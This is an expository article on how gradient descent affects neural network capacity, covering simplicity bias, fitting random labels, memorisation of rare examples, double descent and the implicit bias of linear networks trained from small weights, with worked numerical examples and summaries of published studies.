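# What gradient descent does to model capacity: simplicity bias and feature use in neural networks

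## What capacity means, and the idea that training shrinks it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set during training using examples. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so they can fit far more than the task requires. With enough weights, a network that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs could instead learn an arbitrary division of the same photographs. It could also get every training photograph right by memorizing each one, without learning anything general about cats. In practice, large networks often learn something fairly simple that also works on new photographs. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple functions first, or to end training with them, simplicity bias.

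A common explanation for this is that training shrinks the network's capacity until it fits the task. Another is that capacity doesn't change, and training selects one of the many solutions that fit. An older explanation is that the network starts out simple and uses more of its capacity as training goes on. These explanations are hard to compare, mostly because "capacity" has at least four meanings, and training affects them differently.

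### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a number called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one input, 50 neurons in a single hidden layer and one output has 151 adjustable numbers: 50 incoming weights, 50 biases, 50 outgoing weights and a bias at the output. The designer fixes the architecture (how many layers and neurons there are, and how they connect) before training starts.

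Training needs a loss, a single number for how far the network's predictions lie from the right answers on the training examples. The mean squared error is a typical one. Gradient descent then works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of all the weights, ∇L is the list of slopes (the gradient), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

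A model with two weights can illustrate the process. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example have inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 2. The loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², so any of the infinitely many pairs of weights that add up to 2 fits perfectly. The loss has the same slope with respect to each weight, so gradient descent moves both by the same amount at each step. It ends at (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (2.5, −0.5) if it starts at (3, 0). Both end points interpolate the training data, meaning that they have zero error on every training example, but they give different predictions on almost any other input.

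Weight decay adds an explicit penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In the two-weight model with λ = 0.1, gradient descent now ends at about (0.95, 0.95) from any starting point, and the fit is slightly off.

The aim of training is generalisation, meaning low error on new examples. A network overfits when its error on new examples is much higher than its error on the training set. Overfitting can result from memorisation, in which the network stores facts about individual training examples that do not follow from the general pattern.

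### Four meanings of capacity

The standard textbook treatment of capacity is *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of *Deep Learning* (2016) by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. They informally describe capacity as a model's ability to fit a wide variety of functions, and then distinguish two kinds.

Representational capacity is the set of functions that an architecture can express with some setting of its weights. A polynomial of degree 9 can express every straight line, every parabola and many wigglier curves, and this set is the same whatever its current coefficients are.

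Effective capacity is what a network can fit in practice, given its architecture and training procedure. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that finding the best function in a large family is hard, and that a real algorithm only finds one that lowers the training error substantially, so effective capacity "may be less than the representational capacity of the model family". One way to measure it is to give the network arbitrary labels and count how many it can fit. The training procedure can matter a lot. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) trained the same small networks on the same 20 data points with two algorithms. Conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses information about curvature, reached a lower training error than ordinary gradient descent but overfitted badly. Gradient descent gave smooth curves even in large networks. Because the architectures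 were identical, only the effective capacity can have differed.

Solution complexity is the complexity of the learned function or of the weights that produce it. A degree-9 polynomial that ends training with seven of its ten coefficients at zero might be an ordinary parabola. The number of non-zero coefficients is one measure of complexity. Other common measures are the rank of a weight matrix (how many independent directions it acts on), the norm (the overall size of the weights), the number of distinct neurons, and the description length (how many bits it takes to write the solution down). A steep parabola has few non-zero coefficients but a large norm, so calling a solution "simple" means little without naming the measure.

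Trainability is how well a network can still learn something new from its present weights. For example, if a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is negative for every training example, the neuron always outputs zero and therefore receives no gradient, so gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. The architecture can still represent functions that use that neuron, but training on those examples cannot reach them by adjusting that neuron alone.

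The representational capacity of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute across all possible values of its weights. Gradient descent changes the weights but not the architecture, so by definition it cannot shrink this set. This is true even with weight decay, because a weight that has decayed to zero can still take any other value. Deleting neurons after training does reduce representational capacity, but only because it creates a smaller network. Anyone who holds that training shrinks capacity must therefore mean effective capacity, solution complexity or trainability.

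### The shrinking picture

In its strongest form, the shrinking picture holds that a large network begins with a great surplus of capacity, which is dangerous because it would allow memorisation. On this view, gradient descent removes whatever capacity the task does not need, and the network generalises because what remains matches the task. Pinson (2026) opens *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* from this position, treating it as an established phenomenon that still needs explaining: during training, the theoretical capacity of a network "is reduced to an effective capacity that fits the task".

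Some evidence supports the idea that training shrinks capacity. Engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's weights, or compress them heavily, and lose little performance, which means that far fewer parameters could represent the final function. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) derives a measure of a model's effective dimensionality from statistical physics, treating the number of training samples as inverse temperature. For many deep networks trained on typical datasets, this measure is a tiny fraction of the number of parameters, and it correlates well with the error on new data.

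Neither finding shows that the network has lost an ability it once had. Chen and colleagues also report that their quantity depends on the number of training samples, so it is a property of both the model and the data. We would expect a small value if the data make use of only a few of the directions available to the model, and such a value doesn't show whether the other directions have become unavailable. Pinson uses "effective capacity" for the neurons that remain after merging equivalent ones or pruning those with small weights, in networks with a single hidden layer (the merging worked without loss only when the starting weights were very small). In the terms above, this measures solution complexity, not the textbook's effective capacity, which concerns what a network could fit if given different data.

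Much of this trouble comes from the word "effective". In *Model Complexity of Deep Learning*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) divide their survey into expressive capacity, which is close to representational capacity, and effective model complexity. Hu's tutorial slides, *Effective Complexity of Deep Learning Models*, define the second as the complexity of the function that a model represents with specific weights, which is solution complexity. The slides compare a model to a container. The comparison is useful here because training can reduce solution complexity without reducing representational capacity, just as pouring water out of a jug doesn't make the jug smaller.

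The weak version of the claim that training shrinks capacity is that the final solution is simpler than the architecture required, which is often true. The strong version adds that training leaves the network unable to do what it could have done at the start. Trained networks are easy to compress, but this supports only the weak version.

### The selection picture

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the problem of selecting among solutions by fitting a degree-9 polynomial to a few data points generated from a parabola. The polynomial has more coefficients than there are data points, so infinitely many such polynomials pass through every point exactly. The one their procedure returns has a deep valley between two of the points, where the parabola has none. They remark that there is little chance of choosing a good solution when so many wildly different ones exist.

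One remedy is to use a smaller family of functions. The other is to keep the large family but prefer some of its functions over others. Goodfellow and colleagues train the same degree-9 polynomial on the same points with different amounts of weight decay. With very strong weight decay, the curve goes flat and misses the data. With almost none, the valley comes back. With an intermediate amount, the curve has about the right shape. The model can still represent far more complicated functions, and training will return one of them if it fits the data enough better to outweigh the penalty.

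That last condition separates selection from shrinking, but the difference is one of degree. Goodfellow and colleagues treat excluding a function as an infinitely strong preference against it, and they call preferences a more general way of controlling capacity. In practice, when only a complicated function fits the data, the procedure had a preference if the network finds that function and in effect excluded it if the network cannot.

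The preference can arise without a penalty. In the two-weight model without weight decay, gradient descent from (0, 0) reached (1, 1). The sum of squares there is 2, the smallest of any pair that fits, compared with 6.5 for the pair it reached from (3, 0). This difference came from the starting point and the direction of the steps. Implicit regularisation is a preference among fitting solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term added to the loss. The model also lost no capacity during training, since gradient descent would fit a new target of −7 as readily as it fit the original target of 2.

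But saying that training selects a solution explains little unless we also say which solutions it selects, by what measure they are simple, and why that kind of simplicity should help on new data. Simplicity does not automatically help. According to Wolpert's 1996 no free lunch theorem, which Goodfellow and colleagues cite, all classification algorithms do equally well on unseen examples when averaged over every possible way data could be generated. A preference for small weights or smooth curves helps only if the tasks people care about happen to have solutions of that kind.

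Pinson also describes gradient descent as implicitly selecting favourably initialised neurons. This is consistent with the paper's description of shrinking, because selection is compatible with the weak version of shrinking and conflicts only with the strong version.

### The growth picture

Both accounts so far begin with a network that has too much capacity. In the early 1990s some theorists instead described training as increasing a network's effective capacity. Wang, Venkatesh and Judd (1993), in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, studied a simple kind of network whose prediction is a weighted sum of d fixed functions of the input. Gradient descent adjusts only the d output weights, and the training targets contain random noise.

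In this setting the mathematics is exact enough to follow the network step by step. The training data define d independent directions in the space of weights, each with a strength sᵢ, and gradient descent learns the strong directions quickly and the weak ones slowly. After t steps it has covered a fraction 1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)ᵗ of the distance along direction i. Wang and colleagues square these fractions and add them up, and call the result the effective size of the machine:

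d(t) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − ηsᵢ)ᵗ]²

The effective size d(t) starts at zero and rises throughout training, approaching d. For these machines, d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of representational capacity. It is the largest number of points that, in some arrangement, the model can label in every possible way. Suppose there are two directions, with ηs equal to 0.5 and 0.01. After 10 steps, d(t) is about 1.01, because gradient descent has almost finished with the first direction and barely begun on the second. After 500 steps, it is about 1.99.

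The definition is useful in the formula for the error on new data. Wang and colleagues split that error, to a close approximation, into a fitting error that falls during training and a noise term that rises. The noise term is σ²d(t)/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of examples. Early in training the fitting error dominates and the network improves. Later the two terms become comparable, and after that the noise term dominates. It is best to stop before the training error reaches its minimum, after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of n. Stopping there has the same effect as training a smaller model to the end.

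This is consistent with the point about representational capacity. The VC dimension stays at d throughout training, while the amount of it that training has used grows. However, the proof covers only networks whose hidden layers never change. Such networks cannot learn new features of their input, which is the main purpose of deep networks.

Caruana and colleagues found experimental evidence in networks that do train their hidden layer. On NETtalk, a task of learning to pronounce English text, they trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden neurons and kept the best version of each. Then they trained a network with 800 hidden neurons and compared its predictions with those of the saved networks after every pass through the data. The big network first came closest to the best 10-neuron network, then to the 25-neuron one, then to the 50-neuron one, and so on up. The resemblance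 was substantial, with a squared difference of about 200 to 400 between the big network and the small ones, compared with an error of about 1600 on the true answers. If training stops at the right time, then, the large network's excess size does little harm. Across seven tasks and networks of 2 to 800 hidden neurons, the largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three tasks, and not by much.

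Their explanation is that when a network starts with small weights, gradient descent reaches simple functions before complicated ones. Small weights produce smooth, simple functions, and large weights can develop only after many updates.

One of their results fits the growth picture less well. They also trained a 50-neuron network, with 151 constants, on 21 noisy points from a sine curve, and this time they trained it to completion. The network still produced a good smooth curve, while a polynomial of order 20 overfitted. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, effective size always reaches its maximum if training lasts long enough, but this network apparently stopped well short of what its 151 constants allowed. Growth from a simple start may describe how training proceeds, but some form of selection seems necessary to explain where it ends up.

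### What each picture predicts

The three pictures lead to different expectations about a network that has finished training on an ordinary task.

| | Can it still fit noise? | What has become of the weights the task does not need? | Does complexity fall or rise during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking (strong version) | No, or only poorly | Gone: at zero, or duplicates of others | Falls |
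| Selection | Yes | Still there, with values that do not upset the output | Either; the claim concerns the end point |
| Growth | Yes, with enough further steps | Still there, not yet in use | Rises |

"Fitting noise" can refer to two different experiments. In the first, researchers train a fresh network on random labels. This tests effective capacity, because success means that the architecture and training procedure do not rule out complicated functions. In the second, they take a network that has already learned a real task and train it on something new and arbitrary, which tests trainability. Only the second experiment bears directly on whether training took anything away, because a fresh network has not yet had the training that supposedly shrinks capacity.

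The prediction about unneeded weights only weakly tests the idea that training shrinks capacity. If an engineer can delete half of a network's neurons without harm, training may have shrunk the network's capacity, but it may instead have selected a solution that happens to use few neurons. A stronger test is whether the network can use the spare neurons again when the data change.

Whether training reduces a network's complexity can depend on how complexity is measured, even within a single run. In the networks that Pinson studied with very small starting weights, neurons that began by pointing in random directions came to share a few directions, so the number of distinct neurons fell. The norms of the weights, another measure of complexity, grew over the same run.

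Another quantity with a similar name, manifold capacity, measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds of activations (the neurons' outputs) that different classes produce. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) find in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* that manifold capacity rises as a network learns features useful for its task. A feature here is a property of the input, such as an object's colour or shape. It is decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the activations, and used if changing it changes the network's output. For example, a network that sorts objects by shape may have activations from which colour is decodable, yet give the same answer whatever the colour is.

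## Fitting random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image classifiers on randomly labeled photographs to measure their effective capacity. Nothing in a picture predicts a random label, so a network can match all the training labels only by memorizing them.

Most of their runs used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats and automobiles. Two of the four architectures were cut-down versions of Inception and AlexNet. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or 24 to 35 for each training image. Zhang and colleagues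 trained them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step.

| Network | True labels, regularisers on: test accuracy | True labels, regularisers off: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
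| MLP, three hidden layers | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network in the table reached at least 99.8% training accuracy on the true labels, and training accuracy on random labels was almost as high. After training on random labels, the networks had a test accuracy of about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. Zhang and colleagues did not change the learning rate or other settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

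Networks also came close to fitting random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network that had not been tuned for the task reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% on the test set. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels, and began to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images may lie further apart than photographs from the same category, which would make them easier to separate.

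They also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the level increased. So at intermediate levels, a network learned something general from the intact labels while memorising the corrupted ones.

### Switching the regularisers on and off

Explicit regularisation might explain why the networks generalised on the true labels. Zhang and colleagues tested three common methods: weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as random crops. Dropout sets a random selection of neuron outputs to zero at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any one of them.

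On CIFAR-10, removing augmentation and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from losing augmentation. The drop was larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy fell from 77.84% with all three methods to 59.80% with none. That is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, and augmentation alone brought accuracy back to 72.95%. On CIFAR-10, architecture mattered more than regularisation. With all regularisers off, the small Inception network beat the three-layer MLP by 33 points.

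Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels. AlexNet on CIFAR-10 was an exception. With weight decay, it fitted the true labels perfectly but failed to converge on random ones. For that network, weight decay did in effect exclude solutions that memorise everything, so it can sometimes limit effective capacity.

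### What the experiment rules out

Classical learning theory explains good generalisation by limited capacity. One of its measures, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of a family of functions at matching random plus and minus labels. If it is close to zero, training error must be close to test error. The random-label runs suggest that it is close to one for these networks, which is too high for the theory to give a useful guarantee. Another measure, uniform stability, is how much changing one training example can affect the outcome. It depends only on the algorithm, so it is the same for true and random labels and cannot explain why only the run with true labels generalises.

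The argument does not depend on these particular measures. The small Inception network and its optimiser had the same effective capacity in both runs, enough to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. Training on true labels produced a classifier that was 86% accurate on new images, while training on random labels produced one no better than chance. Low effective capacity therefore cannot explain why the first classifier generalised.

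Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights has the capacity to memorise any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, whatever output value is assigned to each input.

1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, and sort the inputs by that number.
2. Give each input its own hidden neuron, with a threshold just below that input's number, so the neuron outputs zero for every earlier input.
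3. Set the outgoing weights in order. The first makes the output right for the first input, the second corrects the output for the second input without disturbing the first, and so on to the end.

For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table had. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, so the experiments were needed to show that gradient descent finds weights that memorise the labels.

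These runs all started from freshly initialised weights, so they do not test the strong version of the claim that gradient descent shrinks a model's capacity. They also do not show whether networks memorise when trained on true labels.

### How learning from real data differs

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied memorisation by comparing networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise. They argue that effective capacity is unlikely to explain generalisation because it is the same for every dataset, and that any explanation has to take the data into account.

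Arpit and colleagues trained an MLP for one pass through the data, from 100 starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. If the network stored its examples one by one, the real ones should all have been about equally hard. It was evidently learning patterns that many real examples share, and the easy examples were the ones that fitted those patterns.

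They also measured the complexity of the learned function as the fraction of images for which a tiny change in the pixels (at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255) can change the predicted class. A high fraction means many images lie close to a boundary between classes. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the fraction rose gradually during training and then levelled off for both real and random data, but it was much higher for random data. By this measure, complexity grows during training, as the growth picture predicts, and it grows further when fitting the data requires a more complex function.

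When Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. As the network went on to fit the random labels, held-out accuracy fell and the complexity measure rose sharply. Networks seem to learn the shared patterns first and memorise the exceptions afterwards.

More surprisingly, Arpit and colleagues found that when the training set included noise examples, larger networks did better on held-out handwritten digits from MNIST. On clean MNIST, an MLP with 4,096 neurons per layer was already close to the best achievable accuracy. They suggest that the extra capacity lets a network fit the noise without interfering with the real pattern. The evidence is mixed, because they found no relationship between size and held-out accuracy for random labels on CIFAR-10.

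Arpit and colleagues then compared several regularisers, including dropout, weight decay and random noise added to the inputs or hidden neurons. They tested each at a range of strengths, training one convolutional network on real CIFAR-10 and another on random labels. A useful regulariser would lower training accuracy on the random labels without lowering validation accuracy on the real ones. Dropout did this best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to change the network's prediction. Arpit and colleagues accept much of Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that explicit regularisers cannot explain generalisation, but they add that regularisers can greatly slow memorisation.

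Dropout can hinder memorisation with little loss of performance on real data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, argue that this does not show memorisation is useless on real data, because the regularised networks still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. They could still have been memorising whatever the real task required.

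### Memorisation that helps

Feldman and Zhang define a memorisation score for each training example. The score is the probability that a network labels the example correctly after training on the full training set, minus the probability when that example is left out. If networks correctly label an odd photograph of a bee 90% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% of the time when it isn't, its score is 0.7. An ordinary photograph of a bee would score about zero, because a network can learn to label it correctly from the other photographs of bees.

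Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained many networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every example compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and 2,000 for ImageNet.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised examples helped test accuracy more than average, even though many were ambiguous or mislabelled.

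To find out why, they calculated the influence of each training example on each test example, using the same subtraction. They looked for pairs from the same class where the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct answer on the test example by at least 0.15. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs included 888 different test images, nearly 9% of the test set, and for 774 of these only one training image had an influence that large.

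They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Much of the benefit of memorising an unusual image thus came from better accuracy on one or two test images that resembled it.

Some of these pairs are artefacts of the dataset, since CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates. Training images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates of the test image or from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were visually similar images from different sources.

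Feldman and Zhang favour the explanation that real data have a long tail of rare subtypes, such as animals in unusual poses. When a subtype has only one training example, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish that useful example from a mistake, so it has to store both to get high accuracy. Removing the capacity to memorise would therefore lower accuracy on rare cases, which counts against treating that capacity as a dangerous surplus. Feldman and Zhang warn that model compression could cause this loss of accuracy, and that under-represented groups would be affected most.

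### Double descent

As a model gets bigger, its test error often falls and then rises, peaking at the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly. Researchers call this size the interpolation threshold. Beyond it, test error can fall again, a pattern known as double descent. If more capacity meant a greater risk of overfitting, we would expect test error to keep rising.

A linear model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose it has p weights and n training examples, the input features are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the targets contain noise of variance σ². If training starts from zero weights and runs to the end, the noise adds on average the following amount to the squared error on new data:

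- σ²p/(n − p − 1) when p is less than n − 1
- σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1

With n = 100 and σ² = 1, noise adds about 1.0 at 50 weights, 10 at 90 weights and 98 at 98 weights. Above the threshold, it adds about 11 at 110 weights, 1.0 at 200 weights and 0.1 at 1,000 weights.

At p = n, exactly one set of weights fits the data. Those weights have to reproduce the noise, so they are often very large. With more weights than examples, infinitely many solutions fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, as it did in the two-weight model. That solution fits the noise with small contributions from many weights. The formulas cover only the error due to noise. The model also makes errors because it misses part of the true pattern. If extra features capture more of that pattern, the total error falls, peaks and falls again as p grows.

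The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of capacity. Noise harms the models with 50 and 200 weights about equally, but only the larger one can fit every possible labeling of 100 examples. Representational capacity keeps rising as weights are added, while the norm that noise adds to the weights peaks at the threshold and then shrinks, so a larger model can reach a simpler solution as measured by the norm.

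A solution's norm does not reliably predict its test error either. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method exactly to MNIST, and the solution with the smallest norm had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, a standard way of picking out edges and textures, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%.

### How many examples a network can fit

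A linear model reaches the interpolation threshold when it has as many weights as examples. The threshold is less obvious for a neural network. In their work on double descent, Nakkiran and colleagues used the largest number of examples that an architecture and training procedure can fit, which they called effective model complexity. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured this quantity for many networks in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*. They trained each network on a small sample, then retrained it from fresh weights on larger and larger samples until it could no longer fit every example. To check that failures weren't just due to too little training, they confirmed that the loss had settled at a minimum and repeated failed runs three times.

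On random labels, networks fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, although the number of examples they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This is compatible with the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks fitted random labels with at least 24 weights per image. With correct labels, convolutional networks could fit more examples than they had weights on a set of 20 million synthetic images, but MLPs could not. A convolutional network can therefore be too small to fit a set of images with random labels but large enough to fit the same images with correct labels.

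Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated how many more examples, as a percentage, a network could fit with correct labels than with random ones. The larger this percentage, the smaller the difference between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for MLPs. This is partly to be expected, because a network that already predicts a new image's label correctly doesn't need to store that label, so adding the image to the training set uses almost none of its capacity.

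Their comparison of training methods shows that a method can improve generalisation without reducing effective capacity. Weight decay reduced the number of examples that networks could fit. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, improved generalisation without reducing this number, even on random labels. SGD, often credited with a regularising effect, fitted more correctly labelled images than gradient descent on the full training set, but had no such advantage with random labels.

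### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require both generalising and memorising. English speakers know the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped", but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) constructed a problem of this kind that is simple enough to solve mathematically when the inputs have very many dimensions.

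Each input is a list of d random numbers. A fixed linear rule labels most of the training examples +1 or −1, and a coin flip labels the remaining fraction ε, called facts. The training data don't indicate which examples are facts. The learner is scored on how well it applies the rule to new inputs and, separately, on how well it recalls the labels of the facts. This setup differs from a standard problem with noisy labels only in the second score.

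A linear classifier with d weights cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned the rule exactly, it would get half of the facts wrong, and adjusting its weights to fit more of them would make it worse at the rule.

Farné and colleagues then add a very wide hidden layer with fixed random weights and train only the output weights. In the limit of infinite width, the prediction for an input becomes a weighted sum over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the input. The similarity depends on their overlap ρ, which is 1 for an input with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. For this problem, it is enough to consider

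K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the neurons' nonlinear function. The first term responds to small overlaps, and summed over many examples it carries the rule. In the second term the small overlaps are squared, so it almost vanishes unless an input meets itself. It works like a private correction at each training example, which can store a coin-flip label with hardly any effect on other predictions.

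The private corrections also do some of the work of weight decay. With the squared-error loss, the equations for the output weights contain μ⋆² and the strength of weight decay λ only as a sum. For learning the rule, the best value of that sum is

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁²[π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]

With 10% facts and μ₁ = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.94. If μ⋆² is also 0.94, the best amount of weight decay is zero, and the network recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as this method can. If μ⋆² is only 0.3, the network learns the rule best with weight decay of 0.64, but it then forgets some facts. If μ⋆² is 2, the network can recall all the facts, but it learns the rule less well, as if weight decay were too strong.

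In one setting that Farné and colleagues solved, with 10% facts and two rule-following examples per dimension, the lowest error this method could achieve on the rule was 20.84%, compared with 20.08% for the best possible learner. The gap widens with more data because the best possible learner's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, while this method's error falls only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Networks of finite width also need to be wide enough to recall every fact, so the spare capacity is needed here.

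The theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features, so Farné and colleagues studied those experimentally. They trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, with cats labelled +1, dogs labelled −1, and 1,228 automobiles labelled at random. They then froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of weight decay. With random, untrained features, the amount of weight decay that best separated new cats from new dogs left the model wrong on many of the automobile labels. With features from a trained two-layer network, the best amount left fewer of these errors, and with features from a trained four-layer network, it left none.

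The facts evidently remained available in the trained features. Feldman and Zhang had found something similar on CIFAR-100. When they retrained only the last layer of a network, 38 training examples had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, which suggests that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. The automobile experiment is a fairly easy case, though, because all the exceptions belong to a class that looks nothing like cats or dogs. Randomly labelling some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test of whether a network can store exceptions without damaging the rule.

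## Linear networks that start near zero

The random-label experiments show that a large network could fit its training data in many ways, but they don't explain why gradient descent ends at one solution rather than another. This question is easiest to study in linear networks. They have no ReLU or other nonlinear step, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and we can often calculate exactly where training will end.

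Take the earlier two-weight model again, but let its single training example have inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 5. The weights fit perfectly if

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The slope of the squared error is now always twice as large in w₂ as in w₁, so every step of gradient descent runs along the direction (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent again reaches the solution of least norm, here (1, 2), with a sum of squares of 5.

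From (3, 0), gradient descent reaches (3.4, 0.8) instead, where the sum of squares is 12.2. To see why, split the starting point into two parts:

(3, 0) = (0.6, 1.2) + (2.4, −1.2)

The first part lies along (1, 2), and gradient descent lengthens it until it equals (1, 2). The second part contributes 2.4 − 2 × 1.2 = 0 to the prediction. Changing its size would not change the loss, so its gradient is zero and it never moves. The final weights are (1, 2) plus the unchanged (2.4, −1.2).

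The same reasoning works with any number of weights. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that gradient descent from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. With n examples, the weights therefore stay in a space of at most n dimensions, even if the model has millions of them. If the examples are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits them all, and it is the solution with the smallest norm. From any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution closest to that point.

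The norm of the weights depends on the units of the inputs, so a small norm is not an absolute measure of simplicity. If we record the second input, a length of 2 metres, as 4 half-metres, gradient descent from zero finds a different function, with weights of about (0.29, 2.35) in the original units.

### What weight decay does to the unconstrained part

Fitting the data did not change the unconstrained part of the weights, (2.4, −1.2), but weight decay shrinks it. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 times the sum of squared weights and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies this part by 1 − 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.998. The model fits the example almost completely within 50 steps, while the unconstrained part takes about 350 steps to halve. After 1,000 steps it is about (0.32, −0.16), and the weights eventually settle at (0.98, 1.96).

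With a weaker penalty, the end point moves closer to (1, 2). Hardt and Recht show that it approaches the least-norm solution as λ goes to zero. So even a tiny amount of weight decay eventually makes the starting point irrelevant, but this takes time proportional to 1/λ.

Suppose we add a second example, with inputs 2 and −1 and target 10. Only the weights (5, 0) fit both examples, and gradient descent without weight decay reaches them from both (1, 2) and (3.4, 0.8). Gradient descent had left the weights unchanged along the unconstrained direction only because the loss on the first example has no slope in that direction.

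### The frozen subspace

*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020) calls the set of such directions the frozen subspace. The paper studies a "student" model that learns from examples produced by a "teacher", a linear model with random weights and noisy outputs. Every individual weight in the student typically changes during training, just as w₁ and w₂ both changed on the way from (3, 0) to (3.4, 0.8), so the frozen directions are visible only in combinations of weights.

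Call the strength with which the training inputs vary along a direction sᵢ, as in the formula of Wang and colleagues. At time t, with time scaled by the learning rate, each direction contributes on average the following to the error on new data:

(σ_T² + σ₀²)e^(−2sᵢt) + (σ²/sᵢ)(1 − e^(−sᵢt))²

Here σ_T² is the variance of the teacher's weights, σ₀² is the variance of the student's starting weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is again a fitting error that falls, and the second is a noise term that rises. In a frozen direction sᵢ is zero, so the fitting error never shrinks and the noise term stays at zero.

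This is why small starting weights matter. When there are half as many examples as weights, half of the directions are frozen. If the student starts with weights as large as the teacher's, the frozen directions contribute twice as much error as they would from a zero start, and further training on the same data cannot reduce that error.

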